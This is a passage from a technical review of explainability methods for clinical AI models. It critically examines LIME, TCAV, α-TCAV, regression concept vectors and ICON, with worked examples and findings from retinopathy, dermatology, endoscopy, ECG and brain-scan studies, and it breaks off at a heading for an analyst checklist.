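In *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2025) trained ModernBERT, a language model, on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether a patient's hospital stay was longer than the median. They then used LIME to explain the model's predictions.

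For 20 of the notes, they deleted LIME's ten highest-ranked words one at a time. Deleting the first one or two usually reduced the model's confidence in its prediction sharply. After the third or fourth, further deletions had little effect. Deleting random words reduced confidence more gradually. LIME had therefore identified words that affected the prediction, but a reader who gave all ten equal weight would overinterpret most of the list.

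Many of the words also looked meaningless. The most frequent across the 20 explanations included "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores. After the researchers filtered these out, the list contained medical terms such as "pain", "blood" and "cystoscopy". Miok and colleagues regard the meaningless words as a weakness of LIME, but the model may have used them. For example, a longer stay might leave more numbers and formatting marks in a summary. Filtering out such words makes the explanation more plausible but could make it less faithful. It can also remove important information, since "no" reverses the meaning of the finding that follows it.

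In another test, the researchers wrote a short note about an invented patient with chest pain and made 500 copies with parts deleted. The model gave 86 of the copies (17%), including some that were barely readable, a probability above 0.75 for a long stay. This supports the concern that LIME learns from text unlike anything in the training data. But the paper gives no probability for the intact note, so it is unclear how much the deletions changed the output. The invented patient also had no kidney stones, so even the intact note was unlike the notes used in training. The researchers list instability among LIME's problems, but they did not repeat any explanation to measure it.

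The same group tried a remedy in *TT-XAI* (2025). One program extracted up to 512 key phrases from each discharge summary, and another identified medical terms such as drug names. LIME then altered only those words. The researchers compared this version with ordinary LIME on 20 long-stay cases that the model had classified correctly. They deleted the top-ranked words in turn and measured the area under the curve of predicted probability. A smaller area means that the deleted words mattered more. The area was 0.742 for ordinary LIME and 0.668 for the restricted version.

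That is a modest improvement on a small sample, and the paper reports neither the variation between notes nor a significance test. The model was also a weak predictor. Given the full text, it was right about 67% of the time, while always predicting a long stay would have been right 53% of the time.

Restricting LIME to medical vocabulary also limits what an auditor can find. If the model relies on an underscore or a standard phrase in the discharge instructions, the restricted version cannot show this, because it never alters those parts of the note.

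## TCAV: testing whether a clinical concept moves the prediction

SHAP and LIME score a model's inputs. In a table of blood results, each input already has a clinical name, but in a photograph no single pixel is a clinical sign.

For example, doctors grade diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes, from a photograph of the back of the eye. They look for signs such as microaneurysms, which are tiny bulges in the blood vessels. TCAV is designed to let a doctor check whether a grading network uses microaneurysms.

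### What pixel scores leave out

Suppose a heatmap highlights a patch of retina that contains a small bleed, a microaneurysm and a stretch of normal vessel. The network may have responded to any of these, or to the patch's colour or sharpness, and the heatmap could look the same in every case. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* that a heatmap can pick out an object without showing which of its characteristics matters. Pixel scores also share LIME's difficulty with properties of the whole image, such as brightness.

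An expert could outline every microaneurysm and add up the pixel scores inside the outlines. The total would show how much those areas affected the prediction, but not whether they did so because they contained microaneurysms. A heatmap also covers only one image, so someone would have to compare many heatmaps by eye to draw a conclusion about all patients with mild disease.

### From example images to a score

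*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced TCAV. The analyst defines a concept by collecting images that show it, along with a set of random images. The images need not come from the training data, and TCAV does not change the network.

The software runs the concept images and the random images through the network and records their activations at one layer. It then trains a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector (CAV) is the direction perpendicular to the classifier's boundary, pointing towards the concept images' activations.

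This example shows the calculation with two activations, a₁ and a₂, although real layers have thousands. Suppose most microaneurysm images lie above the line 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ = 1.5 and most random images lie below it. The CAV is then v = (0.6, 0.8), which has a length of 1.

A classifier that separates the two sets well shows that the activations contain information about the concept, but not that the network uses this information. In the *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model that drafts radiology reports, linear directions separated X-rays with and without each of 17 chest findings with an average AUC of 0.873. The report says that this alone does not establish that the model uses the findings in its answers.

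TCAV therefore also measures how the output responds when the activations move slightly along the CAV. This quantity is the directional derivative:

S(x) = lim (ε → 0) [ h(f(x) + εv) − h(f(x)) ] / ε = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here x is an image, f(x) is its activations, h is the network's output for one class before conversion to a probability, and ε is the size of the movement. The gradient ∇h lists the slope of the output with respect to each activation. The dot means to multiply each slope by the matching number in the CAV and add the results.

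Counting the positive derivatives gives the TCAV score for a class:

TCAV score = number of cases in the class with S(x) > 0 / number of cases in the class

Suppose the rest of the network computes h = 3a₁ − a₂² as its output for mild retinopathy. The slopes are 3 and −2a₂, so S = 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 × 2a₂ = 1.8 − 1.6a₂. For three patients with mild retinopathy, the results are:

| Patient | a₁ | a₂ | Side of the classifier's boundary | S |
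|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.5 | random images | +1.0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | microaneurysms | +0.2 |
| C | 1 | 2 | microaneurysms | −1.4 |

Two of the three derivatives are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.67. The score doesn't depend on their size. The average derivative is −0.07, because the fall for patient C is larger than the rises for the other two combined.

A positive derivative means that slightly more of the concept would raise the output, whether or not the patient has any of it now. The score is therefore also not the share of patients who have microaneurysms. Patient A counts towards the score despite being on the side without them, and patient C, who is furthest into the microaneurysm side, counts against it.

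The derivative is a slope, so it gives little information about the effect of large changes. It also describes a change to the network's internal activations rather than the addition of a microaneurysm to the photograph, and the altered activations may not match any photograph a camera could take.

Scores of exactly 0 or 1 need careful interpretation because even a weak effect can produce them. If the output is a weighted sum of the activations, the slope is the same for every patient, so any nonzero slope gives a score of 0 or 1, however small it is. This can happen when the analyst chooses a layer just before the output.

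### The significance test

Any two sets of images produce a CAV, even if both are random. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with a new set of random images each time. They use a t-test to check whether the average score differs from 0.5, the average they expect from a meaningless direction. They also apply a Bonferroni correction, which makes the significance threshold stricter when there is more than one test.

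In a network that recognises everyday objects, the concept "dotted" scored high for zebras at one layer, but its CAV failed the test. Among the CAVs that passed, "striped" was always the most important concept for zebras.

A significant result can reflect a small effect. With a standard deviation of 0.1, an average score of 0.52 over 500 runs would pass easily. Repeated runs are necessary because a CAV depends on which random images the analyst draws and on chance in the classifier's training, as *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) explains.

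### Captions with a known answer

Kim and colleagues tested TCAV on networks for which they could estimate the right answer. They wrote a caption on each picture of a zebra, cab or cucumber, and trained four networks on different versions of the data. In one version, every caption named the object. In each of the others, a different share of the captions were random words.

A network could learn to recognise the object, read the caption or do both. To find out which, the researchers tested each network on pictures without captions. If accuracy stayed high, the network had been using the picture.

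For cabs, all four networks relied more on the picture than on the caption, and the TCAV scores showed the same pattern. For cucumbers, accuracy without captions rose as the training captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. This is good evidence for TCAV because the scores tracked a difference between networks that had the same task. However, the test was small, the concept was easy, and the researchers knew to test for captions because they had added them.

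They then used Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, another method based on slopes, to make heatmaps for two of the networks, and showed these to 50 people recruited online. In each of six tasks, a participant saw four pictures with their heatmaps and rated how important the picture and the caption were to the network.

Participants shown the heatmaps picked the more important of the two concepts only 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%). They were about as likely to be very confident when they were wrong as when they were right. Whenever one type of heatmap conveyed the right answer, the other did not.

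The participants did not see TCAV scores, so the experiment does not show that people understand TCAV better than heatmaps. They were also not doctors looking at medical images. But the task should have suited heatmaps, because the caption had its own place at the bottom of the picture.

### Grading diabetic retinopathy

Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a network that grades retinopathy from 0 (none) to 4 (most severe) and discussed the results with a doctor. At level 4, the TCAV scores were high for signs that doctors associate with that level and low for an irrelevant sign.

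At level 1 (mild disease), the network also gave weight to HMA, a type of aneurysm more common at level 2. The network often graded level 1 eyes as level 2. The doctor said she would like to tell the network to give HMA less weight in mild cases.

The two findings are consistent, but the score does not prove that HMA caused the over-grading. Under the paper's formula, a high score at level 1 means that more HMA would raise the output for level 1. The model would move an eye from level 1 to level 2 only if the output for level 2 rose more. Comparing how both outputs respond to HMA in mild cases would test this directly.

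Storås and Sundgaard (2024), in *Looking into Concept Explanation Methods for Diabetic Retinopathy Classification*, ran a more detailed study of six retinal signs. For each sign, they collected 45 images that showed it and 20 different sets of 45 images that did not. They balanced the other signs between the sets, which makes it harder for the classifier to separate them just by telling diseased eyes from healthy ones. They then computed scores on 50 test images from each level and kept only the statistically significant results.

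| Level | Signs with the highest TCAV scores | Comparison with the grading criteria |
|---|---|---|
| 1, mild | microaneurysms | the only sign expected |
| 2, moderate | abnormal small vessels within the retina (IRMA), soft exudates, microaneurysms | IRMA belongs mainly to level 3 |
| 3, severe | microaneurysms, haemorrhages, hard and soft exudates, IRMA | as expected |
| 4, proliferative | newly grown vessels, hard exudates, haemorrhages | new vessels expected only at this level |

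Exudates are pale deposits or patches on the retina. IRMA unexpectedly ranked highest at level 2. Storås and Sundgaard checked the data and found that several level 2 images contained it. They also found that the network had graded several level 3 images as level 2, which they attribute partly to IRMA.

The results for the rarer signs are based on little data. Only one dataset had labels for new vessels, and only 49 of its images showed them, so a set of 45 used nearly all of those images. The CAV may not represent new vessels photographed elsewhere.

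Storås and Sundgaard compared TCAV with a concept bottleneck model, which first predicts the six signs and then grades the eye from those predictions alone. Its advantage is that a doctor can correct a sign the model has missed. Correcting wrong signs in misclassified images raised the average accuracy across levels from 56% to 69%. But every training image needs labels for all six signs, which left much less data. On the combined test set, the bottleneck model graded 25% of images correctly, against 81% for the ordinary network they explained with TCAV.

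### Skin lesions, endoscopy and heart traces

In *On Interpretability of Deep Learning based Skin Lesion Classifiers*, Lucieri, Malik and colleagues (2020) applied TCAV to a network that distinguishes melanoma from ordinary moles and from seborrhoeic keratosis, a harmless growth. They replaced the random images with skin images that lacked the concept, trained 20 CAVs for each concept and compared their scores with those of 50 CAVs trained on random labels.

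Features that dermatologists associate with melanoma, such as irregular streaks and a blue-white veil, raised the output for melanoma and lowered it for moles. Regular patterns did the opposite. Lucieri and colleagues conclude that the network uses disease-related concepts "in the correct way". The opposite effects on the two outputs add little independent support for this conclusion, because the network learned to tell the two diagnoses apart. In one of their two datasets, which had only 200 images, many of the concept classifiers performed close to the random baseline.

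A concept can also overlap almost completely with the class it is supposed to explain. In *Exploring the clinical value of concept-based AI explanations in gastrointestinal disease detection* (Storås, Dreyer and colleagues, 2025), the concept "polyp" had a score of 1 for abnormal images of the gut and 0 for normal ones. Every abnormal test image contained a polyp and no normal one did, so the scores show little more than that the network could recognise abnormal images.

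The concept "instrument" was not significant in that study. Another method, which groups cases by features the network has learned, showed that the network used the endoscope's tube and a small green inset picture to classify images as normal. The inset came from a device that tracks the endoscope's position. TCAV could not have found the inset unless someone had thought to supply examples of it.

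The choice of concepts also limits what *Transparent and Robust Artificial Intelligence-Driven Electrocardiogram Model for Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (Lee, Jang and colleagues, 2025) can show. The model detects a weakly pumping heart from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Lee and colleagues tested nine abnormalities that are known risk factors. Left bundle branch block, a delay in the signal to the left side of the heart, scored 0.984. They present the results as evidence of clinical plausibility, but they compared the abnormalities only with a random concept, not with an abnormality that should be irrelevant. A network that responded to any abnormal trace might therefore have produced similar scores.

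### Health records and kidney injury

*Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records* (Mincu, Baur and colleagues, 2020) adapted TCAV to data that change over time. The paper's network used hourly intensive-care records with 70,770 features to predict acute kidney injury (a sudden loss of kidney function) within the next 48 hours. Its AUC was 0.80.

A concept here is a stretch of a patient's record. To test the concept of painkillers that can harm the kidneys, the researchers used a concept group of patients who had normal kidney function, received one of these drugs and then developed kidney injury. The control group developed kidney injury without receiving one of the drugs. The researchers also matched the groups on age, sex, length of stay and other characteristics, so that the CAV would be less likely to pick up those differences.

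Mincu and colleagues keep three properties of a concept apart:

- The network encodes the concept if a linear classifier separates the two groups better than chance.
- The concept is present in a patient if the patient's activations are moving in the direction of the CAV. An alignment score measures this hour by hour.
- The concept influences the prediction if the directional derivative differs from zero.

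The concept of kidney injury itself, included as a check, had a clear positive influence, as it should. Antibiotics, which stood in for infection, also had an influence. The painkillers' influence was small and unclear, which could mean that the network makes little use of them or that the CAV represents them badly.

The model's inputs did not include sex directly, and the classifier could not separate men from women better than chance. Mincu and colleagues warn against concluding from this that the predictions do not depend on sex, because the patients may have been too varied or the time window may have missed the relevant changes. More generally, a network may still use a concept whose CAV fails the significance test.

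They also warn that alignment scores are not "feature detectors". In one patient, the score for antibiotics rose only after the patient had received the drugs, closer to the kidney injury. The CAV reflected a pattern across many measurements that is associated with antibiotic treatment, so a clinician who used the score to find out when treatment began would get the wrong time.

Another danger is confirmation bias. An analyst can keep changing the patient groups, time window and layer until the expected concept becomes significant. The t-test does not protect against this unless the analyst reports every attempt.

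### Measures instead of categories

Pathologists do not ask only whether enlarged cell nuclei are present. They also want to know how large the nuclei are. Graziani, Andrearczyk and Müller (2018), in *Regression Concept Vectors for Bidirectional Explanations in Histopathology*, replaced the classifier in TCAV with a linear regression that predicts a measurement, such as average nucleus area, from the activations:

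c = v · f(x)

Here c is the measurement, and the fitted vector v, called the regression concept vector, points in the direction in which the measurement increases fastest. The directional derivative shows whether the output rises or falls as the nuclei get larger.

Graziani and colleagues also proposed a score that takes the size of the derivatives into account:

Br = R² × (μ / σ)

R² measures how well the regression fits, μ is the average derivative and σ is the standard deviation of the derivatives. In the three-patient example, μ is close to zero and σ is large, so Br would be close to zero even though the TCAV score is 0.67. If the activations predict the measurement poorly, R² is low, which also brings Br closer to zero.

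They tested the method on a network that detects breast cancer in small patches of lymph node tissue, with a validation accuracy of 92%. Two measures of nucleus texture had clear, opposite effects. Contrast, which is high when neighbouring pixels differ sharply, raised the output for tumour, with a TCAV score of 0.75 and a Br of 0.25. Correlation, which is high when neighbouring pixels vary together, lowered it, with a TCAV score of 0.1 and a Br of −1. The researchers divided all the Br scores by the largest one, so the −1 shows strength only relative to the other scores.

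The new score, Br, was most useful for the Euler coefficient, a shape measure. The regression for this measure was unstable, which suggests that its vector was a random direction. The TCAV test gave a borderline p-value of 0.01, while Br gave a p-value of 1.0, correctly indicating that there was nothing to interpret.

Collecting examples or measurements takes expert time, which may be one reason TCAV is uncommon in medicine. *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* suggests this explanation for medical imaging. The review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) adds that experts often disagree about the labels.

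Janizek and colleagues automate this step. A separate model scores how well each image matches each of about 20,000 common English words and a list of medical terms. A regression then finds a vector for each word, and the average directional derivative ranks the words by importance. They use the ranking to look for concepts that nobody thought to test, then check those concepts by editing the images.

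The ranking was tested on simple artificial images, where a feature could be changed and its real effect on the output measured. The ranking agreed well with the measured effects for six of eight pairs of features, such as squares and circles. The method failed for the two pairs that concerned position in the image, which heatmaps handle best.

In a harder test, a misleading feature was linked to one answer in the training data and to the opposite answer in the images used for the explanation. The method identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that used only correlations between features and outputs. This supports using the network's internal gradients, though the test used geometric shapes, which are much simpler than clinical signs.

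### When TCAV agrees with the guidelines

Several of these studies treat agreement with medical guidelines as a good sign, and Storås and Sundgaard call it encouraging for use in the clinic. Such agreement makes an explanation plausible, but *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), a framework for assessing explanations in medical devices, recommends testing plausibility separately from whether the explanation agrees with the model.

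A sound explanation method should sometimes disagree with the guidelines, because a network may not follow them. The heatmap of the X-ray marker, for example, was faithful to the network but looked absurd to the radiologist. Similarly, if a network had learned to grade retinopathy only from the colour tint of one clinic's camera, a high TCAV score for microaneurysms would match the textbook but misdescribe the network.

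Jacovi and Goldberg identify a related problem with using human-provided labels to judge faithfulness. People need explanations of a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, but a test that rewards agreement with the correct answer favours explanations of what the model should have done. Storås and Sundgaard's network graded 81% of images correctly, but its average accuracy across the five levels was only 62% because it made many mistakes at some levels. An explanation that matched the criteria at every level would not have revealed those mistakes.

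Agreement is stronger evidence when the same method has exposed a difference between models, as TCAV did in the caption experiment. The medical studies mostly apply TCAV to one trained network that the researchers already expect to work. The researchers could also test the same concepts on a network trained with deliberately wrong grades and see whether the agreement disappears.

Disagreement needs checking too, because the fault may lie in the network, the CAV or, as with IRMA at level 2, the reader's expectations.

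## Whether a concept vector captures the concept it is named after

A high TCAV score for microaneurysms means little unless the CAV used to compute it represents microaneurysms. An analyst who concludes from the score that a network uses microaneurysms relies on three claims: that a linear classifier can decode microaneurysms from the activations, that the CAV points towards them and nothing else, and that the network uses them in its prediction.

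Evidence for one of these claims does not establish the next. A classifier can decode a property from a network's activations even if the network does not use it. *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues deleted a property from a network's activations and often found its predictions unchanged. The CAV may also point towards something other than the named concept. Eyes with microaneurysms tend to have other damage, so a CAV trained on photographs of them may point towards diseased eyes in general.

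### Steady vectors, unsteady scores

In *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau prove that, with the concept images fixed, the variance between CAVs from different sets of random images falls in proportion to 1/N as the number of random images, N, grows. Ten times as many random images therefore cut the variance to a tenth. They measure this variance by adding up the variances of the CAV's individual numbers. The proof assumes, among other things, that the CAV settles on a limit as N grows. Experiments on images, tables, text and combined image-and-text models agreed with this result.

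The TCAV score can remain variable even when the CAV is stable. Suppose a class has three patients, and two analysts using different random images get the CAVs (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6). The cosine of the angle between these vectors is 0.96, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle.

| Gradient for the patient | Derivative along (0.6, 0.8) | Derivative along (0.8, 0.6) |
|---|---|---|
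| (1, 0) | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| (−1, 1) | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| (−0.5, 0.5) | +0.1 | −0.1 |
| TCAV score | 1.00 | 0.33 |

Now suppose that with unlimited random images the CAV would lie halfway between the two, at (0.71, 0.71). The derivatives for the second and third patients would then be zero. Any CAV from a finite sample lies slightly to one side of that point, so the score is 1.00 or 0.33 with roughly equal probability. A larger N brings the CAV closer to the halfway point but doesn't change those probabilities. Wenkmann and Garreau call such cases borderline points. In most of their experiments, the variance of the score stayed roughly constant as N rose.

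They recommend averaging the score over repeated runs, as Kim and colleagues did when they introduced TCAV. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.33 for a single score and 0.07 for the average of 25 independent scores. When the supply of random images is fixed, they advise splitting it into several small sets instead of using one large set. An analyst who needs a steady direction, for example to alter a network's behaviour, should use a single large set. Averaging does not make the score easier to interpret. A reader who sees a steady 0.67 still can't tell that the concept has no effect on two of the three patients.

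### Replacing the sign count

The instability arises because TCAV counts signs, so a tiny change in a derivative near zero can add or remove a whole case. Schnoor, Said and colleagues (2026), in *α-TCAV*, replace the count with a smooth function:

α-TCAV score = average of Φ(α × S(x)) over the cases in the class

S(x) is the derivative for case x, and Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. A derivative of zero therefore contributes 0.5, a large positive one almost 1, and a large negative one almost 0. α sets how steeply the contribution rises with the derivative. A very large α gives the ordinary TCAV score, while an α near zero gives every concept a score of about 0.5.

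Schnoor and colleagues recommend a separate α for each case, based on τ, the standard deviation of that case's derivative when the CAV is recomputed from new samples. If the errors are normal and there was no prior reason to expect either sign, then with α = 1/τ each contribution can be read as the probability that the true derivative is positive. In the three-patient example, if each of the CAV's two numbers varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, τ is 0.20, 0.28 and 0.14 for the three patients, and the two analysts get scores of 0.84 and 0.49 instead of 1.00 and 0.33.

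This narrows the gap, but even unlimited random images would not close it. When the true derivative is zero, the estimated derivative and τ shrink together, so the patient's contribution is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Its variance is 1/12, compared with 1/4 for the sign count. A smaller α reduces the variance further. With one such α, a single CAV gives the same result on average as several repeated runs, with no more variance. Contrary to Wenkmann and Garreau, Schnoor and colleagues therefore advise against splitting the images into small sets. Their guarantee depends on the normal model and on a good estimate of the CAV's variability.

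In their tests on bird photographs, the version with the smaller α had the least variable scores and ordinary TCAV the most variable. The ranking of concepts hardly changed, so the main benefit is a better indication of how uncertain each score is. Smoothing cannot correct a CAV that points in the wrong direction. Some attributes were more common in certain species, so a CAV for an attribute could partly represent the species. Comparing birds with and without the attribute within each species changed the results considerably for some attributes.

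### When the examples come from another hospital

The 1/N result concerns only the random images. The concept images can matter more, especially if they come from a different hospital. Maksudov, Curran and Mileo (2025), in *Towards generating more interpretable counterfactuals via concept vectors*, computed vectors for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung, from two public collections of chest X-rays. Each vector came from 250 X-rays with the label and 250 without it. The average cosines were:

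| Vectors compared | Single vectors | Averaged vectors |
|---|---|---|
| NIH with NIH | 0.27 | 0.97 |
| CheXpert with CheXpert | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| NIH with CheXpert | 0.10 | 0.41 |

Maksudov and colleagues interpret these figures as evidence that the vectors are stable across datasets. The vectors are more alike than random directions, which had cosines within a few hundredths of zero. But a cosine of 0.10 corresponds to an angle of 84 degrees, and 0.41 to 66 degrees. If the network's gradients pointed in random directions, two vectors 66 degrees apart would give derivatives of opposite sign for 37% of patients. That is too much disagreement to treat the vectors as interchangeable.

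If the averages within each collection came from different X-rays, chance explains little of the remaining gap between the collections, so more averaging would not close it. Differences in patients, equipment and labelling are likelier causes. The study is limited as evidence about TCAV because its vectors came from an autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce images rather than diagnose disease, and because it used the disease label itself as the concept.

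### Layers and positions

The result can change from one layer to another even when the analyst keeps the same images. Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Explainability*, trained a network on artificial images of coloured and textured shapes. Linear classifiers recognised the shapes in every layer with an accuracy above 93%. Yet for one class, the concept "cross" had a positive influence in one layer and a negative influence in the next.

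Nicolson and colleagues prove that CAVs in two layers can have the same effect on the network only if the calculation between those layers is linear, except for a component that repeats exactly with each step along the earlier CAV. Real networks are unlikely to meet this condition, so TCAV tests a slightly different version of the concept at each layer.

They also scored how far the layers agreed on the direction of influence, from 0 (an even split) to 1 (full agreement). The average was 0.84 for the artificial images and 0.87 for a network trained on everyday photographs. But 23% and 14% of the results, respectively, scored 0.5 or less, meaning that at least one layer in four disagreed with the rest. When a study reports only one layer, readers can't tell whether its result is one of these.

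A CAV can also encode a concept's position. When the example images had stripes only on the left, the CAV represented stripes on the left. An analyst can use this to test whether position matters to a network, but a set of clinical images may have a positional bias by accident. In the team's skin-lesion data, the CAV for dark borders (black strips at the edge of the photograph) depended mainly on the top of the image. Flipping the example images at random made the concept easier to recognise, but the CAV remained lopsided.

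### High accuracy without the concept

Researchers often report the accuracy of the linear classifier, also called a probe, as a measure of the CAV's quality. Low accuracy is a clear warning, but high accuracy is much less informative. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) demonstrated this in *Probing the Probes* by training probes without any examples of the concept.

One experiment trained two probes for each of 148 everyday concepts. For "horse", the first was an ordinary probe trained on 50 photographs with horses and 50 without. The researchers then found 50 other horse-free photographs that this probe mistook for horses, and trained the second probe to separate them from ordinary horse-free photographs. The second probe's training therefore included no pictures of horses. On new photographs with and without the concept, the second probes were right 74% of the time on average, compared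 with 81% for the ordinary probes and 50% for guessing.

The two probes' CAVs had an average cosine of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the CAVs for "sink" and "toilet", which often appear in the same room. Some of the overlap was inevitable because the first probe selected the second's training photographs, so the experiment does not show how much of the 81% came from the surroundings. It does show that a CAV can reach 74% accuracy when it has learned only things that tend to accompany the concept.

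Pictures of what the CAVs responded to also suggest that a CAV can miss its intended concept. The CAV for "car" responded to roads and vegetation. The one for "building" often responded to an upper corner of the photograph, perhaps because a patch of sky indicates an outdoor scene. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that training the probe to ignore position, or to match an outline of the object, generally produced CAVs closer to the intended concept. In medicine, experts would have to spend time drawing the outlines, and outlines don't suit a concept such as overall image quality.

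### Convincing scores from the wrong vectors

Nicolson and colleagues show that an analyst could easily miss such problems in medical images. They trained a network that recognised melanoma with an AUC of 0.91, and made CAVs for 12 clinical features and three possible shortcuts: rulers, dark corners and dark borders.

With random images for comparison, the probes recognised the clinical features with only 50% to 65% accuracy. When the team instead used images that experts had labelled as lacking the feature, accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. The TCAV scores looked convincing in both cases, because irregular and atypical features scored high for melanoma, as a dermatologist would expect, and many scores agreed across layers.

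Regular and irregular vascular structures are opposites, so their CAVs should point in different directions. But in the version with the higher accuracy, the CAV for regular structures was closer to the one for irregular structures (cosine 0.11) than to that of any other concept (all zero or negative). Nicolson and colleagues suspect this happened because both probes used the same comparison images. Each CAV may mostly have pointed from lesions without visible vessels towards lesions with them, whether the vessels were regular or irregular.

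They conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs can produce meaningful TCAV scores. The significance test and the agreement between layers had not revealed the problem, and the faulty result was more persuasive because it agreed with dermatology. They name the skin-lesion study by Lucieri and colleagues, which also contrasted regular and irregular patterns, as one that could have benefited from their checks.

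The CAV for rulers had an accuracy between 80% and 90%, but its influence on the prediction was positive in one layer and negative in a later one. Its accuracy in the two layers differed by less than one percentage point, so accuracy was no basis for choosing between the two results.

### Credit for a concept the network ignores

When two concepts occur together, TCAV can attribute the effect of one to the other. Suppose a network has one activation for microaneurysms and another for haemorrhages, each 1 if the sign is present and 0 if absent. The output depends only on haemorrhages, so the gradient is (0, 1). Haemorrhages appear in 80% of the example images with microaneurysms and in 20% of those without.

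An analyst computes the CAV for microaneurysms as the difference between the average activations of the two sets, a common alternative to training a classifier. The CAV is (1, 0.6), and the derivative is 0 × 1 + 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 for every patient, so microaneurysms get a TCAV score of 1 although the network does not use them. If haemorrhages were equally common in both sets, the CAV would be (1, 0) and the derivative would be 0.

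Balancing the sets works for a few known signs but becomes impractical for dozens of related ones. Rane and colleagues developed ICON to analyse all the concepts together. It estimates the share of the variation in a layer's activations that each concept explains after accounting for the other concepts and the outcome.

The analyst starts with a set of audit images, labelled with the outcome and every available concept. The software uses partial least squares to find the combination of concepts and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. It removes that shared variation and repeats the process until little remains. The software then divides the variation in each combination of activations among the concepts. The concept with the largest weight gets all the variation it can explain, including variation it shares with other concepts, and each later concept gets only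 the additional variation it explains. The shares and an unexplained remainder add up to 100%.

Suppose a single activation has a correlation of 0.8 with melanoma. In the audit images, an artefact has a correlation of 0.9 with melanoma but no effect of its own on the activation. The artefact's correlation with the activation is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, so taken alone it appears to explain 0.72², or 52%, of the activation's variation. ICON starts with melanoma, which explains 0.8², or 64%. Adding the artefact explains none of the remaining 36%.

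### Tests of ICON with known answers

Rane and colleagues first used simulated images, in which they could change a concept and measure its true effect on the activations. They trained 90 networks and drew from a pool of 100 concepts, 85 of which had no effect on the images. They gave ICON and seven other methods the same 500 images and 30 concepts, and measured each method's error from 0 (the true shares) to 1 (complete disagreement):

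| Layer | ICON | Best of the seven other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Two layers before the output | 0.34 | 0.52 |
| One layer before the output | 0.22 | 0.39 |
| Output | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The best competitor at the output was partial R², a standard statistic that measures how much worse a regression fits when one concept is left out. ICON's advantage in the inner layers came mostly from assigning less importance to irrelevant concepts. When the correlation between irrelevant and relevant concepts rose from 0 to 0.6, the importance that linear probes assigned to the irrelevant ones increased 8 to 12 times, compared with at most 1.2 times for ICON.

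The comparison somewhat favours ICON because the true answer was a share of variation, which ICON estimates, while probes and CAVs measure other things. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that the errors of the probes and CAVs partly reflect this difference in scale. The difference does not explain why the probes' errors grew with the correlation.

The skin-cancer experiment used real photographs with an added artefact, the dark circular frame of a microscope lens. The team removed every photograph that already had such a frame and trained a network on the rest. Without changing the network, they then inserted frames into 10% to 90% of the melanoma images in the audit data, which raised the correlation between frames and melanoma from 0.30 to 0.94.

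In the last two layers, ICON assigned the frame under 1% of the total importance in all nine versions of the audit data. An equal split among the nine artefacts and nine diagnoses would give each 5.6%. The probe's figure for the frame rose with the correlation and reached 12%. Two CAV methods gave the frame high scores that fluctuated.

A test with a second artefact, a timestamp, gave a similar result. The team tested a network that had learned to rely on the frame but had never been trained on timestamps, using audit images that had the frame and an added timestamp. ICON again gave the timestamp under 1%. One CAV method gave it about 9%, and the TCAV-based one gave it between 0.5% and 11%, depending on the version of the audit data.

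Treating the true importance as zero is an assumption, because a network can react to an object that was not in its training data. Running the network on the same photographs with and without the frame would have tested this directly. The probe fails even without that assumption, because its figure changed although the network stayed the same. The evidence against the TCAV-based method is weaker because the comparison used the two layers closest to the output, where even a slight effect can push a TCAV score to 0 or 1.

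A method that always reported zero would also have passed these tests, so the team checked that ICON could find a real shortcut. They trained nine more networks on data with frames in 10% to 90% of the melanoma images. The share that ICON assigned to the frame at the output rose from about 0% in the clean network to 43% in the most affected one.

### ICON on brain scans, and its limits

Rane and colleagues also applied ICON to networks whose true workings they did not know. One predicted binge drinking from brain scans with 60% accuracy, and ICON attributed its output mainly to sex. When the team retrained the network on data in which sex and binge drinking were uncorrelated, its accuracy fell to 53%, close to the 50% expected by chance. This drop is independent evidence for ICON's result.

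Another network estimated people's age from brain scans. A linear probe ranked employment status and sex as the most important concepts after age itself, while ICON gave both a share of roughly zero. A statistical test found no significant dependence of the network's estimates on either concept after accounting for age and the other concepts tested. A second test required data in which the concept was unrelated to age. It was possible only for sex, and it also found no significant dependence.

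The paper acknowledges three limits of ICON. It can miss a concept that the network encodes non-linearly. The unexplained share of the variation includes both such concepts and ones that nobody supplied, and the method can't identify the missing ones. In the skin-cancer networks, about 80% or more of the variation in the inner layers was unexplained, so the percentages for the frame are shares of the explained part only.

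The rule for dividing shared variation can also understate how much a network depends on an artefact. Suppose an activation is the sum of melanoma and 0.8 times the artefact, both on the same scale, with a correlation of 0.9 between them in the audit images. Because melanoma has the slightly larger weight, the rule assigns it 96% of the variation and leaves the artefact 4%, although the network depends on the artefact almost as much. The skin-cancer experiment did not test this case, because the audit data for the networks with a learned shortcut had a correlation of only 0.30. If the artefact and the disease nearly always occur together in the audit images, a small ICON share for the artefact is therefore weak evidence that the network ignores it.

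### Checks for an analyst

The following checks run roughly from the cheapest to the most demanding:

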